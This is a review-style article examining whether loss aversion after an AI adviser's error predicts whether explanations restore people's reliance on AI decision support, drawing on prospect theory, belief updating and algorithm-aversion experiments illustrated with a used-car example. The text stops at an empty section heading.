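# Does loss aversion after an adviser's error predict whether explanations restore reliance on AI decision support?

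## What do reliance, loss aversion and explanation mean here?

AI decision support is software that recommends a decision to a person, who is free to accept or reject it. People now consult these systems, or AI advisers, in healthcare, education and business. After seeing an adviser make a mistake, people often go back to human judgment even where the algorithm performs better, a pattern that researchers call algorithm aversion. Designers hope that an explanation will bring them back, and sometimes it does. Loss aversion, a concept from behavioural economics, may help predict when. It is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. An adviser's mistake may feel like a loss, and more loss-averse people may be the ones who stop following the adviser. It is harder to say whether loss aversion also predicts who will return after an explanation.

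Suppose a buyer uses an adviser that marks the asking prices of used cars as reasonable or overpriced. The adviser marks one price as reasonable, the buyer pays €9,000, and a mechanic then values the car at €8,000. The buyer's family needs a second car, and the adviser marks the next listing as reasonable too. The buyer has to decide whether to follow that advice. The screen might show only the verdict, or it might add a note about what went wrong with the first verdict or reasons for the new one.

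The mechanic is necessary to the story because a buyer who never learns what the car was worth has no reason to treat the next verdict differently. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants adjusted to the quality of an AI model's advice only when the experimenters told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

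### Trust and reliance

Reliance means that the buyer acts on the adviser's recommendation. Trust is the buyer's attitude towards the adviser, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. People may also accept advice despite reservations about the system, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out. The car buyer may think poorly of the adviser but follow its recommendation because there is nobody else to ask.

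Even if an explanation raises trust, people may not have started following the adviser again. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

The simplest measure of reliance is how often the user's decision matches the advice. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) stresses that a match isn't evidence of reliance when the user's initial decision already agreed with the advice. Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore ask for a decision first, then show the advice, then let the user revise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures of how much people change their decisions. The switch fraction is how often they change their initial answer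 to the adviser's. Weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far they move towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between it and their first estimate. A buyer who first guesses €8,000, sees a valuation of €9,000 and settles on €8,500 has moved half of the way, which gives a weight of 0.5.

### Why more reliance is not always better

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene as a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis.

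Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured how often each outcome occurred in a situation very close to the car buyer's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people each judged 16 used-car listings and could see an AI adviser's verdict on each one. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the adviser was right on 75% of them. The percentages below are shares of all decisions.

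| | The user follows the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance (54.2%) | Under-reliance (20.8%) |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance (15.3%) | Appropriate reliance, as a justified rejection (9.7%) |

Participants reached the correct answer 63.9% of the time. They would have reached 75% if they had followed every verdict, so more reliance would have produced more correct decisions in this experiment. Whether more reliance helps depends on how often the adviser is right. If users follow advice 10 percentage points more often, whether or not it is correct, and the adviser is right 75% of the time, they gain 7.5 correct decisions in every hundred and lose 2.5, a net gain of 5. If the adviser is right only 40% of the time, they gain 4 and lose 6, a net loss of 2.

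Even with the better adviser, the result reverses if following wrong advice does more than three times as much damage as rejecting right advice, because the 2.5 new mistakes then outweigh the 7.5 that users avoid. The car buyer may well be in that position, since buying an overpriced car costs €1,000, while passing over a fairly priced one means another evening of searching.

Mishra and colleagues also found that users can follow advice more often without getting better at choosing which advice to follow. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, with written reasons for each. With this fuller display, people followed right advice more often (77.4%, against 67.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, against 43.8%), although the change on wrong advice could have been due to chance. Accuracy rose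 from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly because the adviser was usually right, so agreeing with it more often helped. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction formally, defining reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation and treating the ability to tell good advice from bad as separate.

The table's left-hand column includes people who would have reached the same verdict alone, because participants saw the advice before committing to an answer. The table also classifies every decision by how it turned out, which the user could not know at the time. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, counts it as under-reliance when people reject useful AI despite credible evidence of its performance. The car buyer has seen the adviser tested once, and it failed, so rejecting its next verdict is not foolish, even if that verdict proves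 right and the decision falls in the under-reliance cell.

### Explaining a failure and explaining new advice

The note about the first car and the reasons for the second verdict are different things, though researchers call both of them explanations.

A failure explanation is an account, given after an error, of why the adviser went wrong. For the car buyer it might read: "The valuation was too high because the system read the mileage as 48,000 km. The correct figure is 148,000 km." This meets the definition in *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, which requires an explanation to go beyond admitting the fault and give new information about why it occurred. A message such as "something went wrong" does not meet this definition, and in an experiment by Kraus and colleagues described in the review, it did no better than silence.

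An advice explanation comes with a new recommendation and gives reasons for it, such as features or arguments. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, a language model wrote a short argument for each verdict, using the car's visible condition, its technical data or both. The buyer might read that the price is reasonable because the car is four years old, has low mileage and shows no damage in the photographs. The adviser need not have made an earlier error, and if it has, the explanation need not mention it.

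Knowing that the adviser misread the mileage helps the buyer guess when it will fail again, and the buyer can rule out that particular error by checking the mileage. Knowing the reasons for the new verdict lets the buyer check them against the car. Neither explanation is certain to improve the decision. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with the help of an automated aid. Students who knew why the aid might err relied on it more, even when trust in it was unwarranted, so an explanation that restores reliance can also produce over-reliance.

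### Losses and reference points

The reference point is the outcome against which a person judges a result as a gain or a loss. *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents* (2021) gives the example of an investor who holds on to a stock while it trades below the price they paid. The purchase price is the reference point, and selling below it would mean accepting a loss. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman's theory in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (1991) has as its central assumption that losses and disadvantages affect preferences more than gains and advantages do. Economists write the ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on gains as λ. For a person with a λ of 2, a loss of €1,000 weighs twice as heavily as a gain of €1,000. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, builds loss aversion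 into a value function.

The car buyer's reference point is less clear. Compared with the car's true value, the buyer lost €1,000. But if they would have paid €9,500 without help, they still did €500 better with the adviser than they would have alone. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) instead uses the recommendation itself as the reference point. People then feel a loss when they depart from the advice and do worse than if they had followed it, so loss aversion pushes them towards following the adviser. Without knowing the reference point, we can't predict whether loss aversion will make people rely on the adviser more or less.

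### Three claims

The idea that loss aversion explains how people react to a failed adviser contains three separate claims.

1. The user feels the adviser's error as a loss.
2. Loss aversion governs how far reliance falls after the error.
3. Loss aversion governs whether an explanation restores reliance, and how much of it.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) followed 75 people through 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Loss aversion would produce that pattern, but so might belief updating, in which the user revises an estimate of how accurate the adviser is, because one error can be more informative than one success. Similar results are easy to find, but for the same reason they may not support the claims about the felt loss and the fall.

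*Learning to Trust* (2026) estimated how strongly people revised their basic trust in an AI system after each outcome. When the system was overconfident, people revised their trust more after errors (a learning rate of 0.46) than after correct answers (0.29). When it was underconfident, the order reversed, with 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. A fixed tendency to weigh losses more heavily cannot by itself explain this reversal.

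A drop in reliance after an error may also reflect which people see errors. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants sometimes received a recommendation that contradicted a near-certain belief and left that belief almost unchanged. On the next task, they revised their beliefs in only 10.7% of cases, against 22.0% otherwise. This difference could reflect discouragement after an obvious mistake by the AI, but such events were also concentrated among people who revise little anyway, and the evidence was mixed after controlling for this. To test whether loss aversion affects the drop in reliance, a researcher has to measure each person's loss aversion, or experimentally change what counts as a loss, and then see whether the drop changes with it.

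Even a clean result of that kind would not show whether loss aversion predicts recovery. Suppose two groups of users both follow 80% of an adviser's recommendations. After an error, the less loss-averse group follows 60% and the more loss-averse group 40%, so loss aversion has predicted the fall. Half of each group then receives a failure explanation, and the same fall could be followed by either of two outcomes. If the explanation raises reliance by 10 points in both groups, to 70% and 50%, a designer cannot use loss aversion to predict whom it will help more. If it raises the less loss-averse group to 70% and leaves the other at 40%, the designer can.

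The comparison needs the half of users who get no explanation, because users may start relying on the adviser again without one once it has been right a few times. Those whose reliance fell most also have the most room to recover. A researcher who looked only at users who got an explanation could find that the more loss-averse recovered more, and credit the explanation with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

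Reliance may also fall and recover for different reasons. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers think that apologies repair trust by encouraging forgiveness, and explanations by informing the user. Information about the misread mileage may change what the buyer believes about the next verdict, but it doesn't recover the €1,000. A buyer who takes losses very hard and one who hardly minds them might both return to the adviser because they now know what to check. Or the first might believe the explanation but stay away, because even a small chance of losing another €1,000 weighs too much. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises research on robots which found that detailed, specific explanations restore trust better than generic acknowledgements of a failure. That fits the idea that explanations work by informing people, but testing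 whether loss aversion predicts recovery requires comparing people who differ in loss aversion, not just different explanations.

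## What does prospect theory predict after an adviser's error?

In prospect theory, a person first frames a decision, which includes settling on a reference point, and then values each option by its possible gains and losses from that point. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the valuation stage a mathematical form but noted that "no formal theory of framing is available". That gap matters when a person has just seen an AI adviser fail. If they judge the adviser and themselves against the same reference point, loss aversion should make them rely on whichever is more accurate. The theory predicts that they will drop a better adviser for their own judgment only if they use different reference points for the two, or if the error has changed their beliefs about the adviser's accuracy.

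### The value function and the size of λ

Let x be the difference between an outcome and the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman's value function is then:

v(x) = x^α if x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β if x is a loss

The exponents α and β control diminishing sensitivity. When they are below 1, each further euro matters less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median of 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. With these estimates, a gain of €1,000 has a value of about 437, and a loss of €1,000 about −982. Losing a second €1,000 adds about −825, so overpaying for a car by €2,000 feels less than twice as bad as overpaying by €1,000.

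The estimates come from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and other amounts for a flat fee of $25. Some questions measured loss aversion directly by finding the smallest gain for which a student would accept an even chance of winning it or losing a given amount. The median gain was $61 for a possible loss of $25, $202 for $100, and $280 for $150, so the ratio of gain to loss was always near 2.

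The students also gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones, so the theory multiplies each outcome's value by a decision weight instead of its probability. With the weights that Tversky and Kahneman fitted for losses, a 20% chance of a loss counts as about 26%, and a 30% chance as about 33%.

Later estimates of λ are mostly lower. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Healthcare Economist's blog post *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this with two earlier meta-analyses. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles, and Neumann and Böckenholt found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on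 the model, from 33 studies of consumers' brand choices.

Researchers disagree about whether such estimates reflect a general tendency. Tversky and Kahneman call loss aversion one of the basic phenomena of choice, and say that experiments find it both with and without monetary incentives. Brown and colleagues' data give this view some support, because few features of study design correlated substantially with the estimated λ. Sceptics doubt that the classic evidence supports so general a claim, and *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* addresses that doubt by revisiting the 1992 evidence and testing the theory on choices with real payoffs. The estimate of 1.31 also raises doubts about a general tendency, because it comes from gambles over money, as did Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25.

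Even if the estimate of average λ is reliable, it may not predict a particular person's loss aversion. When the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued the same gamble in two sessions, their answers correlated at only 0.55 on average, and the data showed no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking. A user's λ, measured with a handful of gambles, is therefore likely to correlate only weakly with reliance, even if loss aversion affects it.

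### One adviser, several reference points

In this example, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0. An AI adviser is right 80% of the time, the user is right 70% of the time, and λ is 2.25. The example omits the exponents and decision weights to keep the arithmetic simple.

The AI is worth more than the user's own judgment whether the user judges every result against 1 or against 0. Against 1, a right answer is neutral and a wrong one is a loss of 1, so the AI is worth 0.2 × −2.25 = −0.45 and the user's judgment is worth 0.3 × −2.25 = −0.675. Against 0, a wrong answer is neutral and a right one is a gain, so the AI is worth 0.80 and the user's judgment 0.70.

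Other reference points lie in between. The user might compare the result with a performance goal, the accuracy they expected of the AI, or their own accuracy. With a reference point of 0.8, for example, a right answer is a gain of 0.2 and a wrong answer is a loss of 0.8.

| Reference point | Neutral payoff | Value of the AI (80% right) | Value of the user's judgment (70% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
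| Perfection | 1 | −0.45 | −0.675 |
| A performance goal of 90% | 0.9 | −0.325 | −0.538 |
| The accuracy expected of the AI | 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| The user's own accuracy | 0.7 | −0.075 | −0.263 |
| Earning nothing | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The AI has the higher value in every row. For a reference point r, an option that is right with probability p has the value p(1 − r) − λ(1 − p)r, so the AI leads by 0.1 × (1 − r + λr). A higher λ widens that lead unless r is 0, because loss aversion gives errors more weight and the AI makes fewer of them. Restoring the decision weights changes the values against a reference point of perfection to −0.58 for the AI and −0.74 for the alternative, which narrows the gap but keeps the AI ahead.

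Now suppose that the user demands perfection from the AI but is pleased with any right answer of their own. The AI is worth −0.45 and the user's judgment +0.70, so the user rejects the AI even though it is the better adviser. This double standard is enough to produce the result. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), the AI is still worth only −0.20, far below +0.70.

λ has little effect here. If users judge their own answers against 0, a user without loss aversion drops the AI once the AI's reference point rises above 0.10, and a user with a λ of 2.25 drops it once that point rises above 0.08. Loss aversion therefore decides the choice only when the reference point is between 0.08 and 0.10.

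### How an error changes beliefs

Users can also abandon the AI because they lower their estimate of its accuracy. A common model of this estimate is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like running counts of right and wrong answers. A user who starts with Beta(8, 2) thinks as if they had seen 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and estimates the AI's accuracy at 8/10, or 0.80. One error lowers the estimate to 8/11, or 0.73, and a second lowers it to 8/12, or 0.67. That is below the user's own accuracy of 0.70, so the user now expects to do better alone, whatever the value of λ.

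If the AI had been right the first time, the estimate would have risen only from 0.80 to 0.82, so one error moves it four times as far as one success. A researcher who plotted this user's confidence after each outcome might infer a λ of 4, even though the user is only counting the AI's successes and errors.

How far the estimate falls depends on how much experience lies behind it. A user who has seen 80 right answers in 100 also starts at 0.80, but one error lowers their estimate only to 0.79, and it would take 15 errors in a row to lower it below 0.70. Recovery also depends on experience. For the user whose estimate fell to 0.67 after two errors, two right answers raise it to 0.71 without any explanation.

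A different starting belief can make the fall much steeper. Suppose the user thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is always right and a 40% chance that it is right only half the time. Their estimate is again 0.80, but a single error rules out the first possibility and drops the estimate to 0.50. This resembles what *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes as the "perfect automation schema", in which people expect algorithms to be perfect and take any error as proof that the system is fundamentally inadequate. Perfection here is a belief that the error disproves, although it looks like a reference point. Beliefs could also explain the central finding of *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after the same mistake.

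Loss aversion matters more when the user can avoid the decision altogether. A used-car buyer, for example, can pass on a car and keep looking instead of choosing between the adviser's verdict and their own. Suppose a fairly priced car is worth €700 more to the buyer than further searching, and an overpriced one costs them €1,000. The adviser marks a car as reasonably priced, and the buyer thinks the adviser is right with probability 0.80. The possible gain is worth 0.8 × 700 = 560. The possible loss weighs 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 for a buyer with a λ of 1 and 450 for a buyer with a λ of 2.25, so both buy.

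After one error, both buyers lower their estimate to 8/11. The gain is now worth 509 to each, while the loss counts as 273 for the first buyer and 614 for the second. The first still follows the advice and the second does not, although both drew the same conclusion about the adviser. The second buyer requires better odds before risking another €1,000, even if the mistake hurt them no more than it hurt the first.

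### Do people judge algorithms by a different standard?

The best evidence for a double standard comes from Dietvorst's work on performance goals. *People Reject (Superior) Algorithms Because They Compare Them to Counter-Normative Reference Points* (2016) proposes that people use their existing forecasting method by default and then decide whether to switch. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, they decide by asking whether the algorithm will meet a particular performance target. This reference point is "counter-normative" because a person who wants the best forecasts should compare the algorithm with their own judgment. In one study, participants stuck with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better, because it usually fell short of their goal.

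Belief updating can't easily explain that result, since these participants already thought the algorithm was the better forecaster. In the terms of the worked example, they gave the AI a score of −0.325 against a goal of 90% and never calculated their own score of −0.538. Missing the goal may well have felt like a loss. In *Expectations or rational expectations*, Young (2024) builds an economic theory in which goals set expectations and loss-averse people dislike falling short of them. But a person who applied a simple pass mark without any particular feeling about failure would make the same choice.

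The role of the default also makes it harder to predict what happens after an error. A buyer who has followed the adviser on every car for a year may have come to treat the adviser as the existing method. If so, their own judgment now has to meet the target, and the same account predicts that they will stay with the adviser.

Einhorn proposed in 1986, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recount in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people accept that algorithms will err but believe that humans are capable of perfection. On this older view, users turn to human judgment because it might get everything right, whereas under the perfect automation schema they leave the algorithm because it has failed to. A designer would have to lower expectations of the human if Einhorn is right, and of the machine if the schema is right.

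Survey evidence does not fully support either idea. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about systems that predict loan default, reoffending, suitability for a job and healthy behaviour. For instance, respondents estimated how many of 100 insolvent people a credit agency would wrongly classify as solvent, then gave the highest number they would accept. They expected about one in four algorithmic decisions to be wrong, and only a few expected perfect performance. The error rates they would accept were 14 to 21 percentage points below the rates they expected.

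Expected accuracy and the performance goal are therefore different reference points for most people. An adviser can be as accurate as the user expected and still fall well short of what the user considers acceptable. A designer could be badly wrong to assume that an unsurprising error won't feel like a loss.

The survey also counts against the double standard. Neither the errors people expected nor the errors they accepted differed consistently between algorithms and human experts. But respondents were judging experts rather than themselves, and they answered questions about hypothetical cases without first watching an algorithm fail. They may well be more lenient with their own mistakes, which matters because reliance depends on whether people choose the AI or their own judgment.

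### Why a less accurate forecaster can appeal

So far an answer has been either right or wrong, but a valuation can be wrong by a little or a lot, so diminishing sensitivity also matters. If the user takes an exact prediction as the reference point, an error of size e has the value −λe^α. Since λ scales the value of every error equally, it cancels out when the user compares two forecasters, and their preference depends on the exponent α.

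Suppose an algorithm is always off by 2, while a human is exactly right half the time and off by 5 the other half. The algorithm has the lower average error, 2 against 2.5. But if the user's displeasure grows with the square root of the error (an exponent of 0.5), it averages 1.41 per forecast with the algorithm and only 1.12 with the human. This is because reducing an error from 2 to 0 removes more displeasure (1.41) than increasing it from 2 to 5 adds (0.82).

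With the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman found for money, the algorithm again has the smaller loss, 1.84 against 2.06. A user would prefer a forecaster who is exact half the time and misses by a fixed amount otherwise only if that forecaster's average error were less than about 10% larger than the algorithm's. With an exponent of 0.5, the average error could be up to twice as large. Diminishing sensitivity can explain why people choose a much worse forecaster only if it is stronger for errors than it seems to be for money.

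*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found in nine studies with 4,820 participants that people react less to each further unit of error. In one design described by Chicago Booth, participants chose between two forecasting models with the same average performance. They preferred the one more likely to make a perfect or near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to miss by a wide margin. In another, they put a higher price on switching to a model with a better chance of perfect forecasts than on switching to models with the same expected earnings but fewer perfect forecasts.

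The researchers also gave people forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty and let them choose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but like any forecaster, it made fewer perfect forecasts when uncertainty was higher. As uncertainty rose, participants became more likely to choose their own predictions. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

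In an interview with Chicago Booth, Dietvorst gives blackjack as his favourite example. Players in Las Vegas can buy a card that shows the best move in every situation, but someone who follows it still loses about as many hands as they win, and people soon abandon it. A more accurate adviser may not help there, since the remaining errors come from chance. *A Cloudy Future*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Dietvorst and Bharti drew the same conclusion for investing and medicine, where waiting for the technology to improve will not by itself persuade people to use it.

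*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies of online survey workers that measured how people react to errors of different sizes. In one study, participants imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated how happy they would be with each result on a nine-point scale. Going from a perfect prediction to an error of one petal lowered the rating by 2.30 points, and each additional petal of error lowered it by at most 0.95. When the task was to predict the roll of a die, the first step away from a perfect prediction lowered the rating by 5.25 points, and no later step lowered it by more than 0.20.

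These preferences persisted when they cost people money. In an experiment with 502 participants, one model was exactly right on six of nine practice trials and missed the others by 3, 7 and 11. The other model minimized squared error, which determined the bonus, so choosing it paid more on average. Even so, 87% chose the first model. But 92% of another 504 participants preferred a model that was always off by exactly 1 to one that was perfect on two trials out of ten and missed the rest by 4 or 8.

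One of Dietvorst's experiments closely resembles the situation of a user with an adviser. Each of 501 participants made 20 practice predictions and saw the model's prediction and the right answer after each one. They then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine a bonus. For half of the participants, the model was always off by 1. For the others, it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Both versions had the same expected bonus and the same average error of 1, much lower than the participants' own average error of 1.77. Only 11 participants outperformed the model during practice.

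Only 36% of participants chose the model that was always off by 1, while 51% chose the one that was sometimes perfect. Loss aversion can't explain this difference if people measure errors from a perfect prediction, because λ cancels out. A belief that one version was more accurate on average can't explain it either, unless participants misjudged what they had seen. But almost half rejected even the sometimes perfect model in favour of their own, worse predictions, so something besides diminishing sensitivity must also keep people from relying on a model.

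Everyone in the experiment chose only once, at the end of practice, so it does not show how reliance changes after a particular error. It is also unclear how the result applies to financial decisions. Dietvorst points out that people seem to seek risk with prediction errors but generally avoid it with financial outcomes, and nobody yet knows how they combine the two. For example, a buyer might like an adviser that often names the exact value of a car but still refuse to risk €9,000 on its estimate.

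### What an explanation could change

An explanation could bring a user back by changing their reference point. If the buyer expected perfection, the adviser's designers could explain that some faults don't show in photographs and that no valuation can account for them. A more realistic standard may not be enough, though. In the worked example, lowering the AI's reference point from 1 to 0.8 raises its value from −0.45 to −0.20, still far below the +0.70 that lenient users give themselves. The explanation has to get these users to judge themselves by the same standard as the AI, perhaps by showing how often they would have been wrong on the same cars. With a shared reference point of 0.8, the AI's value is −0.20 and the user's is −0.40, so the AI comes out ahead. Experimenters can shift the reference point more directly with loss framing, which describes a payoff as money to lose instead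 of money to earn.

Beliefs are a more obvious target for an explanation. A buyer who learns that the adviser misread the mileage, and who can check the mileage next time, has reason to leave that error out of the count and return the estimate from 8/11 to 8/10. An explanation can also lower the estimate if it reveals, for example, that the system misreads every handwritten document. A short description sometimes seems to be enough to change what people expect. In five studies with 1,167 participants and real incentives, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people made more use of algorithms in financial and healthcare tasks when a label said that the algorithm was learning. The label emphasised that precision increases over time, which gave users reason to expect fewer errors in future.

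Information about an adviser's mistakes can also change how large a loss appears. Suppose the buyer still thinks the adviser is right only 73% of the time, but learns that its mistakes rarely cost more than €500. For the buyer with a λ of 2.25, the possible loss now weighs 307 instead of 614. That is less than the 509 for the possible gain, so following the advice is worthwhile again.

Giving a range instead of a single number might have a similar effect, because an outcome inside the range may not feel like an error. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who predicted outcomes such as sports results and could use an adviser's best guess instead of their own. In all but one study, people tended to choose the advice more often when it came with a confidence interval, a range the adviser thought likely to contain the answer. But a 95% interval worked no better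 than a 75% one. If people liked intervals because they make errors look smaller, the wider 95% interval should have helped more. Perhaps they instead inferred something about the adviser from the interval.

None of these changes requires the explanation to alter λ, but λ may still determine whom the explanation helps. If an explanation brings the estimate of the adviser's accuracy back from 0.73 to 0.80 for the buyers who can pass on a car, the buyer with a λ of 2.25, who had passed after the error, now buys. The explanation doesn't change the decision of the buyer with a λ of 1, who never stopped following the advice. A buyer with a λ of 3 still passes, as they would have before the error, because the possible loss weighs 600 against a gain of 560. Prospect theory therefore doesn't imply that more loss-averse people are always harder to win back, or always easier. The explanation works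 on people who are close to switching between following and rejecting the advice, and to find them a designer would have to know the stakes and the users' beliefs as well as their λ.

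## Why do people drop an algorithm after seeing it err?

The best-known evidence comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*, the 2015 paper that named the pattern. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were. Loss aversion could produce this result, but the researchers did not measure it, and the mistakes participants saw cost them no money. Later studies suggest that people drop an algorithm mostly because they lower their opinion of it, and that they can return to it if they keep seeing its advice. A lower opinion does not fully explain the choice, though, because people often choose their own judgment even when they rate the algorithm as more accurate.

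### The original experiments

In three of the experiments, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read a past applicant's test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted how the applicant had ranked among classmates. In the other two, they predicted where US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. The researchers had built a model for each task from the same kinds of information participants received.

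The forecasts that counted came after a practice stage of 10 or 15 forecasts. Four of the experiments randomly assigned participants either to skip this stage, as the control group, or to see the right answers alongside a human's forecasts, the model's forecasts, or both. In the remaining experiment, everyone saw both. The human forecasts were the participant's own in every experiment except the last, where they came from a stranger who had taken part earlier. Everyone then chose once whether to base their bonus on the human's forecasts or the model's. In the airline task, the bonus was $1 for a perfect forecast, minus 15 cents for each rank of error.

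The largest experiment used the airline task and had 1,036 participants. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of that experiment's data, gives the number of participants in each group who chose the model. The confidence ratings run from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| Seen in practice | Chose the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% (145 of 267) | 3.75 | 2.92 |
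| Their own forecasts | 60% (157 of 261) | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's forecasts | 44% (111 of 253) | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 42% (106 of 255) | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Overall, 57% of the people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own forecasts made no clear difference to people's choices, although those forecasts missed by 8.3 ranks on average and the model's by only 4.3. The model's forecast would therefore have earned participants 49 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for their own.

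The effect was in the same direction in the other experiments that varied what people saw, but its size differed a lot. Calculated from the published test statistics, the correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model was 0.15 in this experiment, 0.12 in the smaller airline experiment, and 0.38 and 0.23 in two admissions experiments. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters had seen the model perform better. Among these people, the drop in choosing the model remained statistically significant in three of four experiments.

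Participants were randomly assigned to see the model perform or not, so seeing it perform must have caused the drop. The experiments don't isolate the effect of a single mistake, because participants saw a series of forecasts, most of them off by some amount. They neither earned nor lost anything in the practice stage, so if they felt the model's errors as losses, they must have been comparing it with some standard of accuracy, such as a performance goal. The data can't separate loss aversion from belief updating, because the researchers neither estimated participants' loss aversion (λ) nor changed which payoffs counted as losses.

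Participants overestimated the model before they saw it perform. In the largest experiment, the control group expected it to predict 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it predicted only 6. People who had seen it perform expected 15 or 16. Much of the drop may therefore have been a correction of inflated expectations. But the control group also expected to predict 17 states exactly themselves, when the real number was 2. People who had seen how their own forecasts turned out halved that estimate too, yet their confidence in themselves was hardly any lower.

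### Before the error, and some time after it

People do not start out averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the control groups in *Algorithm Aversion* chose the model more often than the human. Researchers often cite *Algorithm Aversion* as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, but it doesn't claim to show that.

Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and could then revise their guess. They moved 45% of the way to the estimate if they believed an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they believed it came from other people. People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. This preference weakened when they had to choose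 between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers, although a dislike of algorithms as such should also affect how people judge an algorithm's work.

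*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) examines how long any drop in reliance lasts after an error. In its experiment, 87 people managed a town's flood defences for ten rounds. In each round they forecast the river level, saw an adviser's forecast, revised their own and then learned the true level. Half of them believed that the adviser was an algorithm and half that it was a human expert, but the forecasts were identical. The adviser's first forecast was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting tokens, or about £0.60 of a possible £2 bonus.

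People did not penalize the algorithm more than the expert for erring. The change in weight of advice from the first round to the second differed between the two groups by 0.01, or by 0.08 after controlling for initial expectations, and neither difference was statistically significant. Over the remaining rounds, the weight people gave to the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than the weight they gave to the expert's, even though nobody had explained the first error to them.

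This is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.15). Every participant saw the bad first forecast, so the experiment can't show how much people would have relied on an adviser that had never failed. The screen also displayed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which probably made it easier to treat one bad forecast as an exception. A used-car buyer who has seen only one verdict, which turned out to be wrong, doesn't have that kind of record.

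### Size, timing and type of error

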